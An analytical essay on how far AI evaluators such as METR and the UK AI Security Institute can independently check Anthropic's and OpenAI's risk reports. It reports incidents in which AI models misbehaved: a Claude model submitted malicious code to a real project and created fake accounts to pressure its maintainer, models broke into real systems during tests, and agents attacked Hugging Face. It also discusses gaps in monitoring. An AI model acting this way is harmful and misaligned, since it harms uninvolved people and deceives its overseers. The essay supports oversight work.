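Outside evaluators such as METR also test models, but only with the access the developer grants. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic did not pay for that evaluation, but it could review and edit the summary.

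Government institutes have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it needs developers' cooperation, and it answers to a government that wants fast adoption of AI. Its staff sometimes write papers with the companies whose models they test. For example, one co-wrote a study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues that described AI agents sabotaging code and helping with fraud in simulations. The lead author did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

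Philanthropies worried about AI risk pay for much of the rest, including campaign groups and some academic research.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company called Model 2. Model 2 drew press coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

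Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. The most important are that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a poor substitute for an outside check.

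In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

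It matters why METR agreed, because capabilities are growing quickly. A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable of catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose a company estimates these at 5%, 5% and 20%, and a reviewer estimates them at 30%, 0.5% and 60%. Multiplied together, the company's estimates give a risk of 0.05% and the reviewer's give 0.09%, so both call the risk low. If the next model is more capable and both raise the second estimate to 20%, the company's risk figure becomes 0.2% and the reviewer's becomes 3.6%. This invented example shows how two parties can agree about today's models and still disagree sharply about next year's.

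Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since knowing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But readers of the public version were likely to overestimate the monitoring, and they could not have discovered this by reading the report more closely.

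Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic's comments, METR changed wording and some details of method but none of its conclusions. Authors who know about a veto may soften a draft in advance, although the review's phrase "far from adequate" doesn't sound softened.

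### Four reviews with the same bottom line

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in November 2026.

| METR's review | Anthropic's subject | What METR could use | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
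| May 2026 | Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | The report and some non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models up to July 2026 | The internal version of the report | Agreed that the risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models up to July 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

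In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about overall risk. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. A correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument, so a reader who saw only that METR "agreed" would miss the flaws in Anthropic's evidence.

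In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed Anthropic's position on one of the thresholds meant to warn it when AI is close to automating its own research. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic writes and revises these thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. Its August report lists updates to two thresholds, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

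METR may have agreed four times in a row because the models posed little risk, or because it is reluctant to contradict a company whose cooperation it needs. Agreement alone does not show which. METR's criticisms are more informative, because an evaluator that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would not have published the survey error or described the company's evidence as inadequate.

### Is METR independent?

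METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. Its largest grant up to 2024, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED, the conference organiser. METR's dependence on AI companies for access is therefore a bigger worry than money from them, because it cannot review an internal document that a company declines to share.

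The organization's interests conflict, because its donors worry about dangerous AI, while its need for access gives it a reason to be polite. Nobody knows whether these pressures cancel out, and an analyst should not assume they do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its powers at any time, and it is too close to the people it assesses. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as disqualifying.

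The social ties are a fair concern, but strict rules on personal ties, like those for auditors, might leave evaluators who were independent but unable to spot a misleading test. Few people understand frontier AI models well enough to evaluate them, and most have worked at the companies, with their former staff or for the same donors. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

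Gyges's argument about power is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get the inside access the company had promised evaluators. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. However, a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic agreed to this arrangement voluntarily. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

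So far, METR's closer access has not made its findings more comfortable for Anthropic. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, ABC News covered METR's assessment in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). According to the story, Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

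### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

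The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts come from interested parties. OpenAI needs to avoid appearing to punish safety staff, and the three have reputations to defend. The accounts are also partly compatible, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Whether that deserves dismissal depends on what the rule said and what the employee passed on, and outsiders know neither. Whichever account is right, employees who talk to METR now have a reason to say less, so an analyst should put less weight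 on an evaluator hearing no bad news from OpenAI's staff.

### A benchmark and its hidden sponsor

Independent testers can also have ordinary conflicts of interest over funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added a note to its paper the same day acknowledging OpenAI's support.

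Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Its staff said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that they had been wrong not to insist on telling contributors earlier.

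Epoch promised clearer information for future contributors and prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions the company held, that would suggest they had benefited from seeing them. The test is weak, though. Suppose a model solves 25% of both the 250 open problems and the 50 held back. The standard error of the difference is

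√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 6.7 points,

so only a gap of about 13 points or more would stand out from chance.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, a result that went against its funder's interest. It doesn't show that OpenAI's December figure of 25% was false, because OpenAI had used more computing power in December and the two tests used different sets of problems. But readers who took the December figure as a measure of the product they could buy were misled, and the late disclosure made it harder for them to ask the right questions.

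### Biological weapons: warnings with a shared funder

In 2023 several papers warned that chatbots, especially models that anyone can download, might help people cause a pandemic. That November a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, examined the research in *Propaganda or Science* and objected that the papers showed chatbots giving out dangerous information but did not check how easily the same people could have found it with a search engine. Most of the research also had links to one funder, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

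The missing comparison is a serious flaw whoever paid for the work. The shared funder also gives a reason to think the papers were not independent evidence, since industrial selection can work for charities as well as companies. The same questions apply to the critic, 1a3orn, who favoured openly released models and writes under a pseudonym, so readers cannot check the critic's financial ties.

Later controlled studies compared people using a chatbot with people using only the internet. The earliest, published in 2024, found little or no advantage from the chatbots of the time. Developers' trials of stronger models in 2025 found larger gains on written planning tasks, but a laboratory trial published in 2026 found that chatbot help did not make beginners significantly better at completing the practical work overall. The 2023 papers claimed more than their evidence supported, though the danger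 they described has since become more plausible. Most of the controlled studies are older than the models people use now.

The same small community now does much of the testing. SecureBio, co-founded by one of the scientists behind the 2023 warnings, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. When an AI company, its evaluator and a philanthropy have ties like these, their agreement about biological risk does not amount to three independent opinions.

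### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center is an American non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

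The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Neither point is much disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange with the campaigner Nathan Calvin in which Amodei defended the February change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much better if it is at the frontier. The disagreement is about whether that strategy is safe, and a list of signatures is not evidence either way.

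The organisers have interests too. Publishing the day before the share sale helped them get attention, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic. The variety of signatories adds less credibility than it seems to, because those who want faster AI development have other reasons to dislike a company that supports regulation.

### Are the warnings a bid for regulation?

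In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. According to this accusation, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI so that lawmakers will adopt rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

Amodei replied publicly that month. He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, places its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

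The reply answers the charge as Sacks made it well, because a law that exempts small developers is a poor way to harm them. SB 53 does cost Anthropic less than it might cost a large rival, because Anthropic was already publishing much of what the law requires. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the law's computing threshold. But this is weak evidence of a scheme, because Anthropic may not have known in 2025 that most of those models would fall below the threshold, and one model above it is enough to bring a developer under the law.

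A leaked draft bill gives the charge of capture more support. According to Calvin, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. This would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described, because it would protect Anthropic from regulators rather than from startups. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

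Amodei answered Calvin with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including strict filters against biological misuse and support for chip export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act. Amodei also chose these examples himself, just as Calvin chose which failings to list.

Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology startups, had a stake as well. More importantly, a warning can be both profitable and true, and the controlled trials are the way to check one about biological weapons.

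### When a finding against interest deserves extra weight

A company's admission of a fault is usually more credible than its praise of itself. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic's monitoring is equally likely to be weak or sound. Suppose also that a company with weak monitoring admits it 50% of the time and calls it sound 45% of the time, while a company with sound monitoring calls it weak 2% of the time and sound 95% of the time. If Anthropic says its monitoring is weak, the chance that this is true is 96% (0.50/0.52), but if it says its monitoring is sound, the chance is only 68% (0.95/1.40).

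The calculation assumes that the admission hurts the company. When Anthropic warns that a model can break into computers, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. If a company with such a model says so 90% of the time, and one without it hints at having one 30% of the time, the warning raises the probability that the model has this ability from 50% to only 75%. An admission that safeguards failed has no such advertising value. For example, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic found two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. The August risk report disclosed that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other examples, including an instance of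 unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

An admission also counts for less if somebody else was about to publish it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with a live internet connection and its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, so Anthropic could not have hidden it.

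In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement deserves extra weight because Anthropic could have blamed the missing safeguards and the internet connection, which the institute had set up deliberately. The institute's own experiments also support the judgement. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

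The institute isn't neutral here, because its own test let the model reach a stranger's project, and blaming the model draws attention away from the test's design. The institute's finding that newer Claude models attacked less is also hard to interpret, since those models more often wrote that they were being tested.

Anthropic had been less forthcoming about other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a partner company had wrongly connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the configuration rather than the models' goals. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledged two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Outside pressure probably contributed to the change, so the later account is more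 credible than the letter but less credible than a prompt admission would have been.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how outside access can lead to findings that a company's own search misses. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

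This is only slightly reassuring. A scan that catches just half of all serious incidents would still catch all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so a rate that low is hard to rule out. The known incidents may also have been easier to recognise than others.

### What access would settle the disputes

METR's staff already work in Anthropic's offices, so they could gather better evidence about its monitoring. They could write several hundred staged examples of a model misbehaving, mix them with real transcripts without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 270 out of 300, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. Anthropic could publish the detection rate without revealing which examples its monitors missed.

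Evaluators should also choose their own random sample of internal sessions. Random sampling measures common problems well but is poor at finding rare ones. If 3,000 randomly chosen sessions contained no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the sample size. At that rate, 481 million transcripts would include 481,000 with serious misbehaviour. So evaluators also need to search for suspicious cases, using tools the developer did not build.

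Evaluators need complete data as much as they need good tools. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller records. Evaluators should therefore be able to see a list of the records that exist, not only the records the company sends. The AI agents that the investigators used for analysis also repeatedly omitted evidence and were too confident, so people had to check their work.

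Redactions need a different judge, who could be a third party with security clearance and no stake in either organisation. The judge would decide whether a passage would really help competitors or attackers. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its pilot study of four developers, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful to readers, and an outside judge could confirm it.

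A law that gave evaluators a right of entry, funded by a levy on all large developers, would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw its permission, and would also cover developers that have not volunteered. It could settle disputes like the one at OpenAI by letting employees give confidential information to an approved evaluator, and letting an independent investigator read the messages when a company says that someone went too far.
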